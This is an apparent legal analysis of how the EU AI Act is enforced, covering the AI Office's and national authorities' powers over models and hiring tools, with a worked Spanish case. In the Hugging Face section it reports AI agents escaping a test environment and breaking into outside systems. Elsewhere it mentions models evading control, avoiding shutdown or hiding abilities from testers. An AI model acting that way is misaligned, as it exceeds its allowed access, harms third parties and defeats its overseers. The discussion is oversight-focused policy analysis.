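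ChatGPT does not fit the category neatly. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI said that 159.1 million people in the EU use the search function. Many more conversations involve no search.

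Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on Politico's reporting, takes a narrow view, under which a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They add that even if only search is designated, the chat function could be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Next Web's article treated the scope as guesswork because the full decision was not yet public.

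The scope of the designation matters much less under the AI Act. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office has had exclusive competence over ChatGPT as a same-provider system since 27 July 2026, a month before the designation. The chat function would remain under the AI Office's competence even if the designation covered only search.

The scope could still matter in unusual cases. Suppose OpenAI added a function that analysed photographs of moles and qualified as a medical device. Under the same-provider rule alone, a national authority would be responsible for the function because of the exception for products. If the function were also part of the designated search engine, a literal reading would make the AI Office responsible, because the rule for systems in designated search engines has no exceptions. The medical authority could object that lawmakers created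 the product exception precisely to preserve its role.

Designating ChatGPT adds supervision of the service to the existing supervision of the model, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* points out. The designation does not extend to OpenAI's customers. A company whose staff use ChatGPT is a deployer and remains under national supervision. A software firm that builds its own hiring tool on an OpenAI model is the provider of a separate system, which a national authority supervises unless the tool becomes part of a very large platform or search engine.

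### Fine-tuned and open-weight models

The same-provider rule depends on knowing who developed the model, which is harder to establish once a company has altered another company's model.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, specialised dataset. Suppose the software firm fine-tunes a licensed model on 50,000 past applications. Under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The software firm would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would remain only a system provider, and its national authority would supervise the tool.

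A firm that did cross the threshold would become a model provider, with duties limited to its modification. The hiring tool would then run on the firm's own general-purpose model, so it would become a same-provider system and the AI Office would supervise it. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who should document a model, but a rather arbitrary way to decide who should check a recruiter's screen, because the computing power used in training has little to do with whether recruiters can reverse a rejection.

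The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them. A software firm that builds a tool on the model does not become the model's developer by running it on its own servers. The developer still answers to the AI Office for the model, and the firm answers to its national authority for the tool.

Responsibility is less clear if the model's developer has expressly excluded the EU from its licence. Under the same guidelines, a firm that nevertheless builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider. The firm is then legally the provider of both, but Article 75(1) requires that the same provider "developed" both, and the firm only downloaded the model. The AI Office would certainly be responsible for the model, but the case for its responsibility for the system would be weaker.

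### General assistants in high-risk uses

An employer can automate part of its hiring with a general assistant, for example when a recruiter pastes in 50 CVs and asks for a ranking. Which authority is responsible depends first on what the assistant's provider intended it for.

If the provider markets the assistant for ranking job candidates, that use is part of the assistant's intended purpose. The provider then has to meet the high-risk duties, and the AI Office enforces them if the assistant runs on the provider's own model. National authorities supervise the employer, which is a deployer.

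If the provider did not intend that use, Article 25 can turn the employer into a provider. This happens when someone changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk and the change makes it high-risk. The same applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. The employer would then have to meet Article 14 and the other provider duties, and the company that made the assistant would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

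A national authority would probably be the enforcer. Responsibility under Article 75(1) depends on who the provider is, and for this use the provider is now the employer, which is a different company from the model's developer. The developer might object that the AI Office should stay responsible because the same company developed both the model and the assistant, but that company is no longer the provider for this use.

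An employer in this position could hardly comply, because it cannot redesign the assistant's screen or say how accurate its rankings are, and it has no technical documentation. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with duties that only the model company can fulfil. Employers can avoid this by keeping staff from using general assistants in this way, although an authority may struggle to detect such use.

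Article 75(2) applies to general assistants that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such an assistant breaches the Act, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate the assistant and must inform the AI Board and the other national authorities. The Omnibus kept this 2024 rule without explaining how it fits with the AI Office's exclusive competence.

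The two rules can be reconciled. For an assistant such as ChatGPT, a national authority can contribute evidence and take part in the evaluation, but only the AI Office can decide against the provider. For an assistant that one company builds on another's model, the national authority can still decide but must involve the AI Office in the evaluation. The European Commission recognised this second group when it confirmed, in slides for delegates, that some general-purpose systems fall outside Article 75(1).

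## What powers do the enforcers have, and how have they used them so far?

The AI Office has one set of powers over models and another over the AI systems assigned to it. National authorities have a third set, for the remaining systems. All three sets allow the same maximum fine for neglecting a control duty, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They differ mainly in how an enforcer can get evidence and how much pressure it can apply before imposing a fine.

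### Powers over models

The AI Office normally begins by talking to the company. It has held technical compliance dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. These dialogues are its first choice, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

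The mildest formal power is to request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says the Commission can demand the documents required by Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. For example, it could ask the model company for the results of its deception tests or the reasons behind its safety margin. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

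If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page does not require it to request documents first. This is useful for investigating loss-of-control risks, because a model may behave differently outside the company's own tests even if the company's paperwork is complete.

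Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the company's own employees have when it evaluates the model. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers did, because a company could otherwise read the test questions and train its model to pass them.

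The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must first consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI provider and whether they have had contracts with one in the past 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would probably leave too few candidates, since many people who can test these models have worked with the companies that make them.

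Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures, listed on the European Commission's *Article 93* page: steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, steps to reduce a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Because the first kind doesn't cover Article 55, the Commission can make a company reduce the risk of losing control of its model only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the text sets no such condition for a recall, which is far harsher. A company would presumably argue that a recall without an evaluation is disproportionate.

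A company can also offer commitments, such as stronger monitoring of its model, and the Commission can make them binding before closing the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Commitments are quick and suit a field where nobody is sure which safeguards work, but other developers learn less from them about what Article 55 requires.

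Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, withholds information, denies access to its model or fails to take a measure requested under Article 93. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

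Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

In urgent cases, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This would be the Commission's fastest tool against a model that had started to evade control. It may also be its most vulnerable one in court, because the power appears in the procedural regulation and not in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. A company could argue that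 the Commission has given itself a power that the lawmakers did not grant.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

If the model company also sells a hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the tool under Articles 75a to 75c, which the AI Omnibus added. The Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, with some additions and limits.

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office can ask a company for information about a system by simple request or by formal decision. The company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. It must comply with a formal decision or challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. The Office can also order the company to preserve data, give access to the system and explain how it works, and it can bring in outside experts and auditors.

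Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Some countries require a judge's permission for this. The judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.

Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter premises, so officials who suspect that the model company concealed a failed shutdown test have to ask for the results. They can search the same company's Dublin office for the design documents if they suspect that the hiring tool hides rejected candidates. They could perhaps still use evidence about the model that they found while inspecting the tool, because Article 75a requires only that such information be used for the purposes of the AI Act. The right of entry may help little with American developers, whose research offices are mostly outside the EU.

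For fines, Article 75c borrows the amounts in Article 99, which otherwise apply to national penalties. agentliability-eu.pages.dev summarises them in three tiers, and in each of them the higher figure is normally the limit:

- €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices
- €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including poor human oversight
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information.

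For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the ten-person start-up with its own model and hiring tool had a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000 for a tool that recruiters cannot oversee.

Article 75c puts every remaining breach of the Act in the middle tier, even those that Article 99 does not list. It also provides for daily penalties if a company ignores an order, refuses an inspection or breaks a binding commitment. These can reach 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. Article 101 creates no daily penalties for models, so a company that withholds its test results risks a fine, but not one that grows with each day of delay.

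Like national authorities, the AI Office must give the company a chance to correct a breach. It first sends preliminary findings explaining the measures it is considering. If it then finds a breach, it sets a reasonable period for compliance and can also impose a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and fines go into the EU budget, according to *Article 75c*.

### The powers of national authorities

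National authorities have powers under Article 74 of the Act and under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on product checks. They can demand the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system. They can see its source code only if tests and documents have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements.

Enforcers may seldom need the source code to check human oversight. Regulation 2019/1020 lets inspectors visit premises unannounced and obtain products under a cover identity. An inspector could subscribe to the hiring tool as an ordinary customer, submit some CVs and try to override the rejection of a candidate. If that proved impossible, the authority could order the software firm to correct the tool, stop selling it or recall it.

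Each member state writes its own penalty rules within the limits of Article 99. The amended article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, also allows warnings and other non-monetary measures. An employer who leaves an untrained intern to supervise the tool could therefore get a warning in one country and a large fine in another. Member states also decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies, so a city council that makes the same mistake may not be fined at all. The European Data Protection Supervisor could fine an EU institution up to €750,000.

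The table compares the three sets of powers where they matter for control.

| | AI Office, models | AI Office, systems | National authorities, systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Company must answer | Company must answer a formal decision, but not a simple request | Company must answer |
| Technical access | Up to weights and employee-level access | Access to the system and explanations, source code as a last resort | Data sets and documentation, source code as a last resort |
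| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes, within their own country |
| Strongest order | Recall | Recall | Recall |
| Highest fine for a control breach | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3%, under national rules |
| Daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | Depends on national law |
| Control duties enforceable from | August 2026 | December 2027 | December 2027, or August 2028 for products |

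The AI Office can inspect a model in much more depth than anyone can inspect a system. This suits the two duties fairly well, because a tester may need the weights to find out whether a model hides its abilities, while any customer can see the screen a recruiter uses.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, though reports disagree about when and on how many companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. That date fits a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that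 week.

Other accounts begin with 1 September. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing that day, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes a written statement by Virkkunen. So the requests very probably went out on 24 August, and the Commission confirmed them to the press on 1 September.

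MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* counted more than 30 recipients, but according to Virkkunen, that figure refers to the questions about copyright. Those went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not replied to informal inquiries. Questions about safety went only to some developers of the most advanced models, and she did not say how many or which ones.

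The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how the companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

All of these are relevant to whether people could lose control of a model, though none addresses it directly. An AI that steals a model may be copying itself, and external evaluators can catch a dangerous result that a developer overlooks or plays down.

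Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In May, Christoph had said that the AI Office could either begin by questioning every signatory of the Code as a matter of routine or wait for something to go wrong. The safety requests were closer to the second approach, because they went to selected companies a few weeks after several widely reported incidents.

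According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". If the request concerned an AI system, this would mean that the company may decline to answer. Article 91 does not distinguish between optional and mandatory requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information. The title may instead describe how the Commission intends to escalate. Euractiv reported that a company that does not answer would first receive another request and risk a fine only after that.

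The AI Office also opened three channels for outside complaints and reports, which the European Commission announced on 3 August. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with providers of models or systems can report suspected breaches through a secure whistleblower tool. Firms that build on another company's model can complain about that company through a third channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) cites Article 89 as the basis for this third channel and says that it covers Articles 53 to 55.

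For loss of control, the whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three, because only people close to the developer are likely to know that a model tried to avoid shutdown in an internal test. By contrast, a rejected candidate can notice that a hiring tool is unfair, and a software firm can notice that a model gives false reasons for its scores.

### Hugging Face and the limits of the Act

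In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its powers, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models were involved, including the company's flagship, Sol. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

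This is close to what the Code of Practice means by loss of control, since the models went beyond the limits their developer had set. It is much less clear whether Article 55 applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euronews called the two cases the first test of the limits of the EU's AI rules and found legal experts divided.

The case against applying the Act to models still in the laboratory rests on the Act's definitions. Its rules on models bind companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The definition of such a model, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, however dangerous a company's experiments are, it has no duties under Article 55 for a model that has never left the laboratory.

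Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that reading. Article 55 also covers risks that come from developing a model, and providers must notify the Commission while a model with systemic risk is still in development. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act didn't apply to anything that happened before release.

Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on which models took part. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, it is not covered, because the exclusion ends when a model goes on the market. If the test involved a new version of a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU, the Commission could rely on its 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and including the same company's later work on it. OpenAI could reply that the guidelines do not bind a court.

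The case for the exclusion is stronger for an entirely new model, but the exclusion may only delay the AI Office's questions. Once OpenAI wants to sell the model in the EU, it has to show that the risk of losing control is acceptable, and the AI Office can then ask about the escape. The incident is also evidence about OpenAI's general security, which protects the models it already sells. The exclusion would matter most for a developer that only ever used its strongest models internally.

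A fine for the intrusion itself would face another difficulty, because Article 101 did not yet apply in July and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued into August, such as OpenAI leaving a test environment unsecured.

Withdrawal from the EU market would also be a poor remedy for this kind of event. OpenAI could stop offering a model in the EU but keep testing it in the United States, and an agent that escaped from the test could still reach European servers. Fines and binding commitments are probably more useful than withdrawal for risks that arise inside the laboratory.

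### How the Commission responded

The Commission has not had to settle these legal questions, because it has so far asked for information. A Euractiv headline from the summer, visible in the URL of a link in its August report, indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Notifying the EU suggests that OpenAI took the Act seriously here, though a careful company might do so without accepting that it had to.

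On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act let it deal with such incidents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was fully enforced and that providers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

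In October, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. She said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These subjects match the August questions, so she was probably naming two of the companies that received those questions, not announcing a new round. Bot Mutiny, again relaying Euronews, writes that the Office sent the requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

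In November, the Commission sent both companies more pointed questions, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It reportedly asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The question about effects in the EU matters legally because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level.

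The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. A developer that relies on monitoring to argue that the risk of losing control is acceptable has a weaker case if the monitoring no longer works.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell called on EU leaders to ensure that the Commission uses all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

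The critics' case is stronger on the lack of an evaluation than on speed. Four months is not long for a case of this kind. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's rules taking effect for large platforms, but that none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. However, answers to written questions cannot show whether a model hides its behaviour from its own developer. An evaluation could, and the Commission needs one before it can require OpenAI or Anthropic to reduce a systemic risk. As of late November, the critics were still asking for an evaluation.

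The published accounts of the response mention only the Commission, and national authorities could not have enforced the AI Act against OpenAI over its models. But police, data protection and cybersecurity authorities can investigate a break-in under other laws.

### What national authorities can enforce today

National authorities already have some AI rules to enforce. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing both the bans and the new transparency rules.

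One of the bans bars employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. Suppose an employer uses an unrelated firm's video interview tool that rates how nervous each applicant seems. A national authority can act against both companies now, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. If the tool instead scores the applicants' answers and nobody checks the scores, the authority cannot act under the oversight rules until December 2027.

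Member states have shown some sign of activity under the bans. They shared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to a summary by Uuk that includes no individual cases. The European Commission had warned in August that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

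Even many national cases under the bans would be weak evidence of how the authorities will handle human oversight. An inspector enforcing the emotion ban mainly has to establish what a tool does, while one enforcing Articles 14 and 26 has to judge whether, for example, a recruiter with 400 applications and a stop button is really in control.

### No oversight cases before December 2027

The human oversight duties do not apply yet, so the only enforcement on control so far has been the AI Office's questions to model developers. That is not enough to tell which level enforces better. The Office moved quickly on models, but it had already spent a year talking with a small number of developers. It has no comparable experience with hiring tools or the people who use them.

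Because of the delay, a software firm can still sell a tool that gives recruiters no way to reverse a job candidate's rejection. Data protection law gives candidates some protection in the meantime, because it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and often entitles people to human intervention. But it contains much less about how a tool's screen should help the person who intervenes.

The delay also gives the enforcers time to prepare. The Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that public employers, among others, must complete from December 2027. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and Uuk reports that the Commission invited deployers to try the template. Deployers will have to send the results of their assessments to their market surveillance authority. National authorities will then have written descriptions of many organisations'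 oversight plans, which they can compare with what recruiters actually do.

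## What happens when a national case depends on the underlying model?

From December 2027, a national authority may have to judge whether recruiters can overrule a hiring tool. The answer may depend on a language model that the authority has no power to inspect. The authority is responsible for the tool and the AI Office for the model, so the authority has to ask the Office for help. The Act provides five main channels for doing this.

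| Provision | What a national authority can seek | Condition | Deadline for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(3) | Information about the model behind a high-risk system | It cannot finish its investigation without the information, despite all appropriate efforts to get it | 30 days to supply it |
| Article 75(2a) | Action on a system that the AI Office supervises | Well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect a breach | Four months to say whether it will act |
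| Article 75(2) | A joint evaluation of a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose | Sufficient reason to think that the system breaches the Act | None |
| Article 88(2) | Use of the Commission's powers over the model | Necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks | None |
| Article 74(11) | A joint investigation, which the Commission can also propose | A category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in two or more countries | None |

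### Requests from national authorities

The 30-day channel is most useful for a hiring tool built on another company's model. The national authority keeps the case, but according to the European Commission's Article 75 page, the AI Office enforces access to information about the model and passes on whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool complies.

Article 75(3) borrows its procedure from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which already lets one country's inspectors ask another's for information. According to the version on EUR-Lex (2024), the authority that wants the information must first make all reasonable investigations itself and must send the evidence it has. The other authority can refuse if the request does not show why the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. These grounds probably apply to the AI Office too, in which case a national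 authority cannot count on getting the information within 30 days. An overloaded AI Office could refuse a well-founded request, even though it "shall supply" the information under Article 75(3).

The four-month channel is for systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, such as a hiring tool sold by the model's developer. The national authority sends its request through its country's single point of contact. It must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected breach, and give reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

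The four-month limit applies only to this answer, not to the investigation. If the AI Office goes ahead with an investigation, it must keep the single point of contact informed of major developments. A recital in the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the opening of proceedings, a fine and a recall as examples.

The Omnibus also created a looser version of this request, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. An authority needs only "reason to suspect" a breach and does not have to go through the single point of contact, but the AI Office has no deadline for answering. This version may suit an authority that still has limited evidence. The risk is that the AI Office will treat a poorly reasoned Article 75(2a) request as an Article 75a request and so avoid the deadline.

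Article 75(2) requires a joint evaluation once a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a general assistant breaches the Act. This would not help with the hiring tool, because it has only one purpose. Article 88(2), reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets an authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but does not require the Commission to reply.

The European Commission's *Article 74* page describes joint investigations into categories of systems. If Spanish and Italian inspectors both found hiring tools that hid rejected candidates, and the risk was serious, either country's authority could propose a joint investigation of such tools. The AI Office would help coordinate it, but the article does not require anyone to take part.

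An authority without language-model specialists can also ask the Act's scientific panel for help. Under the rules in Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025), the AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request and must give reasons for a refusal. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. They could help inspectors design a good test of the hiring tool, but this would not give the inspectors access to the model.

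Authorities can already use Article 75(2a) for suspected breaches of the bans and the transparency rules. Article 75(3) will be of little use before December 2027, because it applies only to investigations of high-risk systems.

### Help for the AI Office

The AI Office needs help too, because the systems it supervises are used across the EU. Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to cooperate actively with the AI Office and to assist with inspections in their countries. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must intervene, with the police if appropriate. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf, or borrow that authority's experts if the authority agrees.

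Article 75(1c) adds a rule for the public sector. If a Polish city council used the model company's hiring tool and the AI Office needed access to the council's data, the relevant Polish authority would have to assist.

In return, national authorities receive some information. The AI Office must send a copy of each information request about a system to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. It must also inform that authority before an inspection. Under Article 75(1d), the AI Office must notify the authority for each market concerned before restricting, banning or recalling a system. The authority has no veto, so Spain could not block the withdrawal of a tool that Spanish employers rely on. The AI Office must consult national authorities on other matters "where appropriate", which leaves it a lot of freedom.

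When a provider reports a serious incident to the AI Office, Article 75(1a) requires the Office to inform the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. The Office must also follow most of the rules that bind national authorities after such a report. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* quotes these rules, which require the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days and, if the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights law, to inform the national bodies that protect those rights. So if the model company reported that its tool had rejected candidates because of their names, the AI Office should tell an equality body, though the rule does not specify which country's.

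### A worked case

Suppose a Spanish supermarket chain uses a hiring tool that first went on sale in mid-December 2027, after the oversight duties had started to apply. When a recruiter restores a rejected candidate, the tool passes this decision to a language model, which draws up the final shortlist. Spanish inspectors restore 100 test candidates, and the model leaves 30 of them out again. The tool fails Article 14 because recruiters cannot reliably reverse its output.

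The calendar covers this case twice, first with a tool from an independent software firm and then with one from the model's developer. Any step with a time limit in the Act takes the full time allowed. For other steps, the calendar assumes that the Spanish authority works quickly. It ignores public holidays.

| Date in 2028 | Tool from an independent firm | Tool from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
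| 10 January | The Spanish authority starts to evaluate the tool | The Spanish authority starts to examine the supermarket's use of the tool |
| 31 January | It asks the AI Office for information about the model | It asks the AI Office to act against the provider |
| 1 March | Last day for the AI Office to supply the information | The AI Office is considering the request |
| 2 to 16 March | The firm can comment on the planned order | The same |
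| 17 March | The authority orders the firm to correct the tool | The same |
| 7 April | Last day for the firm to correct it | The same |
| 10 April | The authority can ban the tool in Spain | The same |
| 31 May | Other countries and the Commission can still object to the ban | Last day for the AI Office to say whether it will act |
| 10 July | Without objections, the ban counts as justified and other countries must act too | Any investigation may still be under way, with no deadline |

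### If an independent firm made the tool

The Spanish authority can demand the firm's documents and test the tool on its own. Because wrongful rejections put candidates' fundamental rights at risk, it can also use the procedure described on the European Commission's *Article 79* page to order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. It must normally give the firm at least 10 working days to comment first, but in urgent cases it can hear the firm afterwards. The firm has to correct the tool for all its customers in the EU, not just those in Spain.

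If the firm does not do so, the authority can ban the tool in Spain and must notify the Commission and the other countries. They have three months to object. The calendar does not include a second hearing, on the assumption that the authority has already heard the firm's views on a possible ban.

The authority can't obtain the model company's test results on its own. It may want them because the software firm blames one faulty version of the model, which the model company has since replaced. The inspectors' tests show how the tool behaves today, but not whether that version caused the fault or whether the fault is likely to return. The software firm doesn't have the results, and the model company tells the inspectors that it answers to the AI Office. After these attempts, the authority can make its request under Article 75(3).

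The authority may not need the AI Office's answer, however. Article 14 requires that recruiters be able to reverse the tool's output, regardless of what prevents them. If the authority began the hearing on 31 January without asking the AI Office, it could ban the tool about a month earlier. Article 75(3) also allows a request only from an authority that cannot conclude its investigation, so one whose own tests already prove the breach may not qualify.

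If the software firm were based in Germany, the Spanish authority might also need its German counterpart to obtain the firm's documents. That request has a separate 30-day limit.

### Who can make the developer change the model?

The Spanish authority cannot order the model company to change its model. It can ask the Commission to order the change under Article 88(2), but the Commission may not have a suitable power either.

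The European Commission's powers under Article 93 are poorly suited to a model that sometimes disregards a recruiter's decision and drops names from a shortlist. Enforcing Article 53 would only produce better documentation, such as a warning about the fault. An evaluation is unlikely to find a systemic risk, since the model probably just follows instructions poorly. A recall over such a fault would be hard to defend as proportionate.

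The Spanish authority would have only a weak argument that the procedure incorporated by Article 75(3) gives it a stronger right. That procedure also lets one national authority ask another to take enforcement measures without delay, but Article 75(3) covers only access to information, and Article 88(2) deals separately with requests to use the model powers.

If the same model also ignored instructions to stop while it was operating servers, the AI Office would have good reason to evaluate it for loss of control, and the Spanish results would be useful evidence. The results would reach the European Commission even without a request, because a national authority must report its findings if it considers that the breach extends beyond its own country. The evaluation could still take a long time, because the Commission sets the deadline for access to the model case by case and its procedural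 rules contain no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

The AI Office might get a quicker result by talking to the developer, as it prefers to do. The developer has commercial reasons to fix a fault that causes its customers trouble.

The software firm has some leverage of its own. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the AI Omnibus attached fines to that duty. Article 88 reserves enforcement of the chapter on models for the Commission, but Article 25 is outside that chapter. A national authority could therefore argue that it may fine a model company that refuses to make such an agreement.

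The firm can also complain to the AI Office, for instance if the model company left a known fault out of its documentation. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the firm before closing them without a fine. But the firm must give its name. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file, and the company the firm complained about can see the file to defend itself. A small firm that depends on one supplier's model may well decide not to complain.

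The simplest remedy in this case does not require changing the model. The software firm could use ordinary code to add restored candidates to the shortlist after the model has finished, so that the model cannot remove them. This is probably feasible within 15 working days.

Some faults, such as false reasons for a score, have no such workaround. The firm may then have to switch to another model, and the Spanish authority can press it to do so by threatening a ban. The model company would lose a customer but would still not have to change anything.

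### If the model's developer made the tool

If the model company sells the tool itself, the Spanish authority has no power over the provider. The authority sends its evidence to the AI Office under Article 75(2a), and the Office has until 31 May to say whether it will act. If a different company had sold the tool, a Spanish ban could have been in force for seven weeks by then.

The AI Office could be much faster than this. With clear test results, it could answer within days, and it can use its investigative powers before formally opening an investigation. But it has to hear the company first, and the Act sets no deadline for the decision.

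Once the AI Office acts, it can get information about both the tool and the model directly from the company, so nobody has to wait 30 days for another authority. Its decision can apply throughout the EU without a three-month period for objections.

The AI Office can also get round the difficulty of changing the model by ordering the company to make the tool comply with Article 14. The Office doesn't have to prove a systemic risk to do this. The company can comply by changing either the tool or the model, but for a fault with no workaround, such as false explanations, it might have to change the model to keep its tool on the market.

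This makes the same-provider route slower to start but potentially more effective against faults that come from the model. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Four months of unreliable shortlists could keep many candidates from getting a job, and suspending the tool at one supermarket would protect only the people who apply there.

### Gaps in the flow of information

Under Article 75(3), the AI Office decides which information is relevant, although it has not examined the tool. It might send the model company's general documentation but leave out a test in which the model ignored corrections to a list, because no one at the Office connected the test with hiring. The Spanish authority would not know that anything was missing, and Article 75 gives it no way to appeal.

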